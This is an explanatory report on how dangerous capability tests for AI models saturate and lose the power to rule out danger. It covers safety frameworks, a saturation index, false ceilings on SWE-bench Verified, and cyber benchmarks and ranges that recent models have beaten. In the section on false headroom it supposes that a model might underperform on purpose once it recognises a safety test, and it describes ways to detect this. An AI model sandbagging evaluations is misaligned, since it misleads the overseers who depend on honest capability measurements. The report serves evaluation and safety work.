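# Forecasting when dangerous capability tests for AI will saturate, and planning their successors

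## What dangerous capability tests are for

A dangerous capability test measures whether an AI model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as breaking into a computer network or helping someone make a pathogen. The companies that build the most advanced models run these tests before release, and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute run their own. Many of the tests have the same format as benchmarks that companies use to advertise their models, such as coding benchmarks, with a set of tasks, a grader and a percentage score. But a high score on a dangerous capability test, such as one on virology, may oblige the company to add safeguards before it can sell the model.

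That obligation comes from a safety framework, a developer's published policy setting out which protections each level of dangerous ability requires. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote its first in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar ones within months. These frameworks were voluntary, but they have since influenced law. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes them as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. OpenAI (2026) published a separate document in May explaining how its practices align with the Californian and European rules.

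### How a framework uses a test

Anthropic (2026), reviewing the first two and a half years of its policy, calls the idea behind it a conditional, or if-then, commitment. If a model exceeds a certain level of ability (a capability threshold), the company must bring in stricter safeguards. In a 2025 call for better tests, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy pointed out that people who disagree about how fast AI will advance can accept the same commitment, since nobody has to act until a model reaches the threshold.

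OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives the most detail on how this works. It sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas, which are biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In biology, a model is High if it can give a novice (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. It is Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can carry out the whole engineering cycle without people. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a High model and while it is still developing a Critical one. Where it had not yet worked out what the safeguards for a Critical model should be, the 2025 text committed it to halting further development.

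Nobody can test the High threshold directly, because that would mean giving novices a chatbot and seeing whether any of them produce a working pathogen. OpenAI instead uses automated tests, which it calls scalable evaluations. Each has an "indicative threshold", a score fixed in advance at which the model may have reached the High threshold. The results go to an internal Safety Advisory Group, which can find that the model has crossed the High threshold and recommend safeguards, find that it hasn't, or ask for a "deep dive", meaning slower evidence such as expert probing or laboratory studies. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. If the model scores below the indicative threshold on every automated test, the group may recommend no further action, so low scores can end the inquiry before anyone gathers the slower evidence.

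Google DeepMind (2024) planned to run "early warning evaluations" often enough to give notice before a model reaches what the company calls a Critical Capability Level. The company has since added a lower tier of tracked levels to catch less extreme risks sooner (Flynn, King and Dragan, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, 2025, updated April 2026). The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still lists capability thresholds but does not specify in advance which evaluations will be used to decide whether a model has passed them. OpenAI began rewriting its safety rules in August, Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

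### The proxy argument and its one-way force

The argument that a model is safe to release because it scored low on a test is called an inability argument. *Safety Cases* (2024) sets out the standard form. A red team, whose job is to think like attackers, lists the ways a user or the model itself could cause an unacceptable outcome. The team then designs proxy tasks so that a model that can't do them also can't carry out anything on the list. The model fails these tasks even after the developer has trained it specifically to do them. The argument also assumes that this training brings out what the model can do, that the model won't gain the ability later while in use, and that the red team is about as inventive as the people and systems it stands in for.

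*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) shows how test results can support a safety argument about hacking. It starts with the easiest route to harm, on the grounds that a model that can't manage the easy route is unlikely to manage a harder one. In its example, a technically minded non-expert uses a model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice, the next skill tier up. Evaluators test finding weaknesses and exploiting them separately, using "capture the flag" puzzles in which the solver breaks into a practice system and retrieves a hidden string. They measure performance in several set-ups, which can include the model alone or a person working with it. If no set-up reaches the apprentice's level, the developer can argue that the model does not raise the non-expert to that tier. The argument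 is weakest where it relies on assumptions that no score can check, such as that the puzzles resemble real attacks and that the list of routes to harm is complete.

All of this assumes that any model that can do the dangerous task can also do the proxy, just as anyone who can swim the English Channel can swim a length of a pool. If so, a model that fails the proxy can't do the dangerous task. Passing the proxy implies very little, because the proxy is easier by design.

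Bayes's rule puts this more exactly. Let D mean "the model can do the dangerous thing". Then

- a fail multiplies the odds of D by P(fail | D) / P(fail | not D);
- a pass multiplies the odds of D by P(pass | D) / P(pass | not D).

As an invented example, suppose a model capable of D would fail the proxy only 2% of the time, while harmless models fail it 80% of the time. A fail divides the odds of danger by 40, and a pass multiplies them by about 5, which is a useful warning. If general progress continues until harmless models pass 95% of the time, a pass multiplies the odds by only 1.03. The test has then become uninformative, even though no model has become dangerous. It has lost its rule-out power, the ability to show that a model is below a danger threshold.

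Anthropic was in this position with biology, and called it a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the passes weren't strong evidence that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* had earlier described the same problem across the industry. Developers had relied on their models being too incompetent to be dangerous. A model that does very well on the benchmarks isn't necessarily dangerous, but its developer needs some other way to show that it is safe.

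Two biology studies discussed in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, show how far a pass can mislead. In one, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In the other, a laboratory trial with 153 participants, access to AI made no significant difference to how many completed a multi-stage procedure. The written protocol was a proxy for laboratory work, and the gain on it did not appear in the laboratory trial. That trial used models from mid-2025, so it is weak evidence about later ones. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) suggests that before anyone extends a proxy's results to tasks unlike it, the proxy should predict performance on similar tasks, for example with an R² above 0.25. That is a modest threshold,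 since it leaves up to three quarters of the variation unexplained.

A pass can count as evidence of danger if the task is close enough to the dangerous act. Open Philanthropy calls this ruling a risk in. It notes that Cybench, a well-known set of hacking puzzles, measures only a precursor and does not test whether a model can discover elite "zero-day" vulnerabilities, which are flaws that nobody has yet reported. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated August 7, concluded only that the company could not rule out Critical hacking ability in its GPT-6 Astra model. By September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) had ruled this risk in, concluding that the model met the Critical threshold. Experts had set Astra to attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it had built working attacks on both from previously unknown flaws.

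### One task from each domain

Most dangerous capability tests fall into three domains. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with that model, has examples of each.

A typical cyber challenge is one of the 869 in ExploitGym. The model receives a program's source code, a description of a known flaw and an input that triggers it. To earn any credit, it must build a working attack, run it against a remote machine and bring back a secret string that the machine generates on the spot.

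The biology example is TroubleshootingBench. Scientists with doctorates wrote out laboratory procedures they had used themselves, added a realistic mistake, such as homogenizing a sample improperly, and described the failed result. The model has to work out what went wrong. OpenAI tests troubleshooting because it suspects that a lack of hands-on know-how, which is rarely written down, is one of the main things that keeps novices from making a weapon.

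Autonomy covers long stretches of unsupervised work, above all AI research, because a model that speeds up AI research could make every other danger arrive sooner. One OpenAI test uses 41 real bugs from the company's own experiments, each of which took experienced researchers hours to days to fix. Astra scored 78%, below the indicative threshold for High.

The gap between a test and the danger it stands for varies by domain. A cyberattack happens entirely on computers, so a test can closely resemble a real one. Biology tests are mostly written, but causing biological harm also takes materials, equipment and hands-on skill. A pass is therefore hardest to interpret in biology.

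### What goes into a score

A model's score on a dangerous capability test depends on both the model and the effort put into testing it. That effort, called elicitation, includes the prompts, the tools, any extra training, and the "scaffold", which is the software around a model that lets it run code, keep notes and try again. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) give an example in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. On a benchmark of one common type of software flaw, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the examples. Another team gave the same model a better scaffold, and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when allowed several attempts.

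Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests can establish a lower bound on what a model can do but never an upper bound. That limit alone would undermine the proxy argument even when a model scores low. For misuse by people, though, they allow an exception in principle if evaluators are better than the attackers at drawing out the model's abilities. They doubt that current evaluators meet this standard, and they see no such exception for a model acting on its own. OpenAI also treats its results as a lower bound, and tries to compensate by testing at the highest settings, with the best available scaffolds and with versions of the model that hardly ever refuse. On a multiple-choice test of tacit laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63% as graded and 90% when OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer. The indicative threshold was 80%, so whether Astra crossed it depended on how refusals were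 counted.

The computing budget is the part of elicitation that costs money. It sets how much text the model may generate, how many attempts it gets, and how long it may run. Astra's attack on the browser took 29 hours, with up to 64 subordinate agents working in parallel, so a test that stopped after a day would have recorded a failure. Adapting the attack to the official release took another 12 hours.

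Human baselines provide a comparison for a model's score. For a set of 322 virology questions, the non-profit SecureBio recruited 36 virologists, who averaged 22.1%. OpenAI took the score of the expert at the 78th percentile, 30.8%, and rounded it to 31% for use as an indicative threshold. Nobody knows how far this measure of expert performance on a quiz is from the point at which a novice becomes dangerous. For three new tests of biological design that lack a human baseline, OpenAI set provisional thresholds through internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts.

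### Ranking models and ruling out danger

People want these tests to rank models, showing that this year's is stronger than last year's, and to rule out danger. They often don't separate the two purposes.

Astra scored 55.8% on the virology questions, far above the 31% line, so the result cannot support a claim that the model is below the High threshold. The test can still rank models because a perfect score is a long way off. SecureBio, which ran its own version, reported that Astra had the highest score it had seen. By contrast, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, in which models build attacks on known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried. ExploitBench is saturated, meaning that it can no longer separate the best models because they score near its ceiling. A test's ceiling is the highest score it allows in practice, which is often below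 100% because some questions are faulty.

Conversely, a test can fail to distinguish two models but still provide evidence that both are below a capability threshold. In one of OpenAI's tests for Critical ability in biology, a model predicts how well variants of a harmless virus shell will assemble. Astra scored 0.528 and its predecessor 0.529, both below the provisional threshold of 0.600.

A test's shelf life is the time until it loses the ability it was built for, so it depends on which ability one means. A safety commitment usually needs a test that can rule out dangerous capabilities, and a test can lose that ability while it still seems to rank models well. Whoever maintains such a test has to keep answering four questions. Has it saturated, or already stopped ruling anything out? If not, when will it? How long before that date must work on a successor begin? What happens to the commitment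 that relied on the old score?

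## Deciding whether a test has saturated

Tests meant to stay hard for years now saturate in months, according to Stanford HAI's annual survey of the field, the *AI Index Report 2026*. Deciding whether a particular test has saturated requires a definition that works on a list of scores. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) offers one.

By one definition, a test is saturated when the best models' scores are too close together to separate statistically and are also approaching the test's ceiling. If the scores are close together but well below the ceiling, the test has only stagnated. Stagnation can come from a limit that current models share, from noise, or from a flaw in the test. A saturated test needs a successor, but a stagnated one can be worth keeping because it may start to separate models again once someone finds a better training method or gives the models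 better tools.

The definition of saturation doesn't use human performance, because human baselines are often missing or inconsistent, and models that have passed the human level can still differ from one another.

### Calculating the saturation index

Akhtar and colleagues express the closeness of the top scores as a number between 0 and 1, the saturation index. The calculation starts with noise. A score is an average over a limited number of tasks, so some of it is luck. For a score s (as a fraction) on n tasks, the textbook standard error is √(s(1 − s)/n). The paper replaces n with a smaller "effective" size, n^α:

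SE(s) = √( s(1 − s) / n^α ), where α lies between 0 and 1 and is normally 0.5.

With α = 0.5, a test of 500 tasks counts as about 22. The adjustment is needed because the benchmarks in the study range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and under the textbook formula the largest would look far from saturated just because of their size.

The next step compares the best score, s₁, with the fifth-best, s₅. The standard error of the gap between them combines the two separate errors:

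SE_Δ = √( SE(s₁)² + SE(s₅)² )

Dividing the gap by this error gives the normalised score range, and the index follows from it:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE_Δ

index = exp(−R²)

If the five best models have identical scores, R is 0 and the index is 1. As the gap grows relative to the noise, the index falls towards 0. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation very high if the index is at least 0.9, high from 0.7 to 0.9, moderate from 0.3 to 0.7, and low or very low below 0.3.

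Suppose a test has 40 tasks. The best model solves 38 of them (0.95) and the fifth-best solves 34 (0.85). Then s₁(1 − s₁) is 0.0475 and s₅(1 − s₅) is 0.1275, which add up to 0.175. The rest depends on α:

| | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective number of tasks | 6.3 | 40 |
| Standard error of the gap | 0.166 | 0.066 |
| R | 0.60 | 1.51 |
| Saturation index | 0.70 | 0.10 |

The same two scores could therefore put this test on the border of high saturation or well inside the low band.

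Other benchmarks behave similarly. When Akhtar and colleagues changed α from 0.5 to 1, only 18.3% of their benchmarks stayed in the same band, though most of the rest moved only to a neighbouring one. The ranking of benchmarks by saturation hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.92). The index is therefore reasonable for surveying many tests but poor for applying a fixed cut-off to one small test, which is what the maintainer of a dangerous capability test would want to do.

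Neither setting is entirely correct. Setting α to 1 assumes the tasks are independent. If the 40 tasks are really eight simulated networks with five steps each, a model that gets stuck early on one network fails several tasks at once, and the effective number of tasks is closer to eight. A better approach is to measure the noise directly by repeating the runs and recalculating the scores on random resamples that keep related tasks together.

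The bands are also lenient, because a test can have "low" saturation when its best and fifth-best models are statistically tied. By the paper's criterion, two scores differ at 95% confidence only if the gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which corresponds to an index of about 0.02. In the example, the gap of four tasks is less than 1.96 standard errors even with α = 1.

The paper uses five models because fewer give unstable estimates and more would mix in older models. A company that runs a private test only on its own models may have to go back a year or more to find five. The spread in scores then includes old progress, which makes the test look less saturated than it is.

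### Findings from 60 benchmarks

Akhtar and colleagues calculated the index for 60 text-only benchmarks. They drew most of them from 61 reports that major AI developers published between January 2022 and November 2025, and added others to cover more languages and formats. Twenty-three researchers recorded each benchmark's age, size, format and known faults. Saturation was high or very high for 29 of the benchmarks, and very high for 14 of those.

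Age and the number of test questions predicted saturation most consistently. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. That trend was not statistically significant on its own, but age remained one of the most consistent predictors in a regression that included the other properties. The finding about size partly follows from how the index is calculated. The formula for the standard error includes the number of questions, so a larger test gets a lower index even with the same scores. Making tests larger is still useful, because larger tests can detect smaller differences.

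The study found no benefit from keeping test questions private. The paper treats this as evidence against private tests lasting longer, but only 4 of the 60 tests were private, so the study could easily have missed a real benefit. Tests with open-ended questions lasted no longer than multiple-choice ones. Tests written by experts looked less saturated than others of a similar age, but the comparison is uncertain because the groups differed in age.

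None of the 60 benchmarks covers hacking or weapons-related biology, so the percentages may not apply to dangerous capability tests. They are still a reason not to trust a test just because it is new.

### Checking rule-out power separately

A low index doesn't show that a test can still rule anything out, because the index compares models with one another, while rule-out power depends on how one model's score compares with a threshold. For instance, SecureBio's virology questions can still rank models, even though GPT-6 Astra scored far above the threshold.

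A score below the threshold isn't enough either, because scores are noisy. If a model solves 20 of 40 tasks, its score is 50%, but the upper 95% confidence limit is about 63%. With a threshold of 60%, the model's true success rate could still be above the threshold.

The problem is worst for long, expensive tests, where evaluators may make only a few attempts. Suppose a model tries to take over a simulated network ten times and fails every time. If its true success rate is p, the chance of ten straight failures is (1 − p)^10. The highest p that still leaves a 5% chance of this result is

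p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26.

Zero successes in ten attempts is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate of up to 26%. At the top of that range, an attacker who made five independent attempts would have a 78% chance of succeeding at least once. To lower the limit to 5%, evaluators need 59 failures in a row, and to lower it to 1% they need 299. Even then, the limit applies only to the tasks and elicitation they used.

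### False ceilings

A false ceiling is a score that looks like the highest possible but isn't. The best-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports from open-source software projects. The model receives a report and the project's code, and writes a fix without seeing the tests that will grade it. Although this is a general coding benchmark, it has had a role in safety decisions. Anthropic included a hard subset among the autonomy tests for Claude Opus 4.5, and OpenAI linked tracking such skills to its Preparedness Framework.

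OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, after experts screened 1,699 older problems for faults. By February 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and the audit found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In one, the tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name the bug report never mentioned, so a correct fix that used another name would fail. In another, the report described one problem but the tests checked for three.

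That comes to about 82 faulty tasks out of 500, which suggests a ceiling near 84%. The best model scored 80.9%, so the test appeared to have almost no room left to measure improvement.

OpenAI also found that models' training data had included some of the answers. Every model it probed, including ones from Anthropic and Google, could reproduce the original fix or details of the problem statement for some tasks. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Its written reasoning on one of them included information from a later version's release notes about a parameter that the tests required but the problem statement didn't mention. OpenAI stopped publishing scores on the benchmark and urged other developers to do the same.

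Scores then rose above the supposed ceiling. In April, Anthropic reported 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview. By September 1, the best score on Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard, which uses the same simple software for most models, was 97.0%. A model with that score fails 15 tasks. If the tasks were unchanged, it must have passed at least 67 of the 82 that OpenAI had found faulty, so most of the tasks OpenAI had described as "extremely difficult or impossible" were evidently possible.

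How much of the rise came from memorisation is disputed. Anthropic had a Claude-based auditor estimate how likely it was that each fix was memorised, then recalculated the scores without the suspicious tasks. Mythos Preview kept a large lead over the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 however strict the filter was, and it also improved on private tests, so Anthropic concluded that memorisation did not explain the gains. This is good evidence that Mythos Preview is the better programmer, but weaker evidence that 93.9% measures its skill accurately, because Anthropic also saw signs that the model had memorised some of the harder tasks. Memorisation can inflate a score without changing which model ranks higher, but safety thresholds depend on the score itself.

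The saturation index would not have helped. With α = 0.5, it is 0.99 for the five best models of early 2026 on Vals AI's leaderboard, which scored between 77.4% and 78.8%, and 0.92 for the five best in September, which scored between 95.4% and 97.0%. The index was therefore higher when the best score still had 18 points to rise. Akhtar and colleagues use the best observed score as a stand-in for the ceiling, so the formula doesn't distinguish a stagnated test from a saturated one. With hindsight, SWE-bench Verified had only stagnated in early 2026. Data from March, which Amin (2026) analysed in *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, gave a hint of this. The five best coding models were within 1.3 points of one another on SWE-bench Verified but 9.1 points apart on a test of scientific reasoning.

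The false ceiling affected at least one forecast. In a comment on the LessWrong forum's thread *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* (2026), a forecaster described a method for converting SWE-bench Verified scores into time horizons. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it can complete with 50% probability. By this method, an increase in score from 80.8% to 93.9% raised the 50% time horizon from 6 hours to 34. The forecaster had never published the method because they assumed that the benchmark would saturate well below 100% and that, unless they knew where, the results "could really be anything".

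Subtracting the share of faulty tasks from 100% is an unreliable way to find a ceiling, because models can pass some faulty tasks. OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement, and the best score there rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. Subtraction would give a ceiling of 70%, which models had already passed. Some of the broken tests rejected correct fixes, but others were so lax that an incomplete fix could pass.

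Estimates of the ceiling also depend on who audits the test and what counts as success. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, which now labels the benchmark "Flawed", gives an earlier estimate that 5–10% of the tasks had errors, implying a ceiling of 90–95%. METR, a non-profit that measures how well AI systems work on their own, used a stricter standard in *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). It asked project maintainers whether they would accept various fixes into their code. The maintainers would have accepted only 68% of the original human-written fixes, so a perfect programmer might not score much higher under this kind of grading.

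Published error rates can also be misread. Stanford HAI's report gives an error rate of 42% for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but the underlying chart plots "Precision@50". That term normally means the share of faulty questions among the 50 that a screening method ranked most suspicious. Applying the 42% to the whole test would put the ceiling at 58%, which is probably far too low.

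### False headroom

The opposite mistake is to think a test has room left when models could already score much higher. Some of the headroom, the distance between the best current score and the ceiling, may exist only because evaluators did not get the models' best performance.

Anthropic's results on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, show how large the effect can be. Claude Mythos Preview scored 82% under the standard rules. Some tasks were ambiguous, and the time limits penalised models that think for longer or run on slower servers. With repaired tasks and a four-hour limit, roughly four times the original, it scored 92.1%. If the ceiling is 100%, more than half of the apparent headroom came from the test conditions. Anthropic made both changes together, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

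Epoch AI measured significantly higher scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 after it upgraded its scaffold, test environments and limits on how many tokens a model could process. The UK AI Security Institute's token cap on its cyber tests can also hold scores down. For a dangerous capability test, this is worse than a planning error because a model that looks safely below a threshold may be above it with a larger token budget.

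A model might also underperform on purpose, for example if it recognised a safety test and had learned that high scores lead to restrictions. If several models did this, their scores could cluster below the ceiling and look like ordinary stagnation. Giving the models more time and better tools would not necessarily reveal it. Evaluators can check whether a model fails tasks that weaker models pass, and can train it directly on similar tasks to see whether its score jumps. A jump would not prove intent, because training can also teach new skills, but it would show that the original score understated what the model could soon do.

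### A checklist

1. Write down whether the test is meant to rank models or to rule out danger. If it is meant to rule out danger, fix the threshold before looking at the scores.
2. Compare the upper 95% confidence limit of each model's score with that threshold. After zero successes in n independent attempts, the limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n).
3. Calculate the saturation index with α at both 0.5 and 1. If the answers disagree, estimate the noise from repeated runs and resampled tasks.
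4. Have experts examine the tasks that the best models fail, and a sample of those they pass. Treat the resulting ceiling as an estimate, and drop it if a model exceeds it.
5. Check for training exposure by asking models to reproduce the answers and by giving them newly written tasks of the same kind.
6. Rerun the best model with more time, a larger computing budget and a better scaffold before counting any headroom.
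7. Call the test saturated only if the top scores are still bunched together after these checks and the remaining failures are mostly the fault of the tasks. If rule-out power has gone, start on other evidence without waiting for saturation.

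## How long cyber tests have lasted

A record of how long a test lasted needs four dates: when it was first used, when a model first got a notable score, when the test could no longer rule out a dangerous capability, and when it saturated. For hacking tests, the first and last dates are usually easy to find because people announce new tests and record-high scores. People rarely announce the third, so one has to look for when testers stopped finding the results reassuring.

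### Cybench

Cybench has the fullest history. Its creators published it in August 2024 with 40 capture-the-flag puzzles from four competitions and rate each puzzle's difficulty by how long the first human team took to solve it, according to the project's website. The hardest took expert teams nearly 25 hours, and GPT-4o solved 12.5% of the set in 2024, according to AI World's *Cybench, a yardstick AI outgrew* (2026).

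| Model | Date | Cybench score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 12.5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 55% or 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 82% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 93% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 100% |

The May and August 2025 scores and the lower September figure come from the tracking site TakeoverBench. The other Claude scores come from Anthropic and, from November onwards, leave out one to five puzzles that the company did not run.

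The best score on Cybench passed 90% in February 2026, 18 months after the test's launch, and Anthropic declared it saturated. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the company did not class as a frontier model, also reached 90% in Anthropic's tests. Progress had been very uneven. Two successive Opus models scored 38% in the summer of 2025, and by February the best score was 55 points higher. Anyone looking at the results in August 2025 could have thought that progress had stalled and that the test would last for years.

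The date when Cybench scores reached 90% is only approximate, because Anthropic has revised its score for Opus 4.5. It first reported 0.82 on 39 puzzles, then 0.79 on 37. After the release of Mythos Preview, it reported 0.89 on 35, according to a summary page titled *Cybench*. Dropping puzzles can't fully explain the last change, because the number solved rose from about 29 to about 31, so the company must also have changed the runs or the set-up. By the last score, Opus 4.5 had almost reached 90% in November 2025, three months before the official crossing.

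It is harder to say when cyber tests lost their rule-out power, because Anthropic had no capability threshold for hacking and never named a Cybench score that would count as dangerous. It did treat puzzles about exploiting insecure software as rule-out tests, and it counted a puzzle as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 30 attempts. A puzzle that a model solves on only 10% of attempts has a 96% chance (1 − 0.9^30) of being solved at least once in 30, so a test scored this way saturates long before the average score nears 100%.

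In November 2025 Anthropic still concluded that Opus 4.5 did not have catastrophically risky hacking abilities. In February 2026 it reported that Opus 4.6 had improved in ways that could help attackers as well as defenders, and it announced new safeguards against misuse. Its puzzles probably stopped being able to rule out dangerous abilities between those two reports. Anthropic's own network challenges, in which a model must work across several machines, saturated just as quickly. Opus 4.5 was the first Claude model to solve one without help, and Opus 4.6 solved all five that Anthropic ran.

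People who put more effort into elicitation saturated the tests sooner. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* quotes David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, who had concluded by the last quarter of 2025 that public hacking benchmarks were "totally saturated". Slater said the company's agents, with extra training and human expertise, had beaten all of them within four weeks. Armadin sells AI attack testing, so it has an incentive to make this claim, but the timing is plausible given that Opus 4.5 scored 82% without that help.

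### Two other public tests

ExploitBench, the test of attacks on a browser's JavaScript engine, saturated much sooner, after about four months of public use. When Anthropic published early results in May 2026, every language model could trigger the known flaws in the test's 41 environments, but only models since Opus 4.6 got past a certain point. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 100%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

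People gave up early on CyberGym, a test in which models reproduce known flaws in open-source software. The LessWrong essay *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated* quotes Anthropic's safety document for Opus 4.6 as saying that current benchmarks could no longer track progress in hacking. But Opus 4.6 had scored only 66% on CyberGym, and the best score later rose to 83.1%, for Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 is just 1.3 points behind on the LLM Stats leaderboard, but that small gap is misleading. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* judges the April version of Mythos Preview to be much better than GPT-5.5 at developing attacks, and attributes part of the confusion to comparisons on nearly saturated benchmarks.

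### AISI's short tasks and the token cap

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models' hacking abilities since 2023. Its "narrow" suite consists of 96 self-contained tasks, of which it uses 70 for comparisons over time. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* divides the 70 by the experience a person would need:

| Tier | Typical experience | Tasks |
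|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Technical background, little security experience | 18 |
| Apprentice | About 1–3 years in security | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3–10 years | 19 |
| Expert | 10 years or more | 8 |

No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of attempts at that level, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

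AISI also gives each task a length, the time a human expert would need. It timed people on just over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. It uses these lengths to estimate a model's 80% time horizon, the task length at which the model has an 80% chance of success. Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 16 minutes.

A model's time horizon can be calculated only if the model succeeds less often as tasks get longer. The longest task in the suite takes 12 hours and only six take eight hours or more, so a model that solves nearly all of them has no measurable horizon. To prevent this, AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes). AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that without this cap, success rates are too high to calculate time horizons.

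By May 2026 even the capped suite was nearly saturated. Mythos Preview solved all six long tasks on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and on the sixth once AISI removed the cap. Six tasks are too few to show much about how the models would do on others. If the six were a random sample of all hacking tasks of that length, a perfect record would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a model that can solve only 61% of such tasks (0.05^(1/6)).

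The token cap is a reasonable way to keep a trend line going, but AISI acknowledges that it understates what models can do, so a low score under it doesn't prove that a model lacks a capability. AISI allows 100 million tokens on its simulated networks, 40 times the cap, and models were still improving at that limit. Recent models benefit more from extra tokens than older ones did, so the cap understates their ability more and probably makes progress look slower than it is.

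### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

Short tasks test one skill at a time rather than the dozens of linked steps a real attack requires. In the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) explained that the institute had moved from adapting competition puzzles to building its own simulated networks, known as cyber ranges, because the puzzles were too simple and left out the monitoring that real defenders do.

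The Last Ones is a cyber range with about 20 machines in four sub-networks. The attack has 32 steps, from first exploration to full control, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. The attacker starts with access to the network, nobody defends it, and setting off an alarm has no consequences. A run with the full 100 million tokens cost about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6.

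Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32, in 3 of its 10 attempts, and averaged 22. Its other seven attempts averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than Opus 4.6, so most of the improvement in the average came from the three complete runs.

AISI then received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5. With so few attempts, that difference could easily be chance. A second range, Cooling Tower, gave better evidence that the new version was stronger. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes this range as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The earlier version had failed to complete it, getting stuck among the network's ordinary office computers, so its failure didn't show whether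 it could attack industrial equipment. In May the newer version completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts.

The Last Ones could no longer be used to rule out dangerous capability from April, nor Cooling Tower from May, even though neither was saturated. Until then, AISI could cite models' repeated failures to take over a small, weakly defended network by themselves, but one success was enough to end that argument. AISI claimed only that a model could now take over such a network by itself, and in the same April post it warned that ranges without defences would soon stop separating the best models.

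Both ranges can still be useful for weaker models. GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model (one that anyone can download) when AISI tested it, kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of The Last Ones and then stalled. AISI put leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier, so a range that can no longer rule out danger in the newest models may stay useful for open-weight ones for about that much longer.

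### Zero Energy

AISI responded with a series of harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. The company's office, management and research systems are administered separately, and a model has to gain administrative control of the research systems. AISI built the range with the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. Zero Energy has encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated machine for administrators, and automated protection on its computers. Unlike the earlier ranges, which contained deliberate weaknesses for models to find, it has no planted route, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

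The range took five months to design, build and secure. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs it completed, and an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth (EconoTimes, *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests*, 2026). OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer" (quoted in Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026).

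| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Completed runs solved | 11 of 11 | 12 of 12 |
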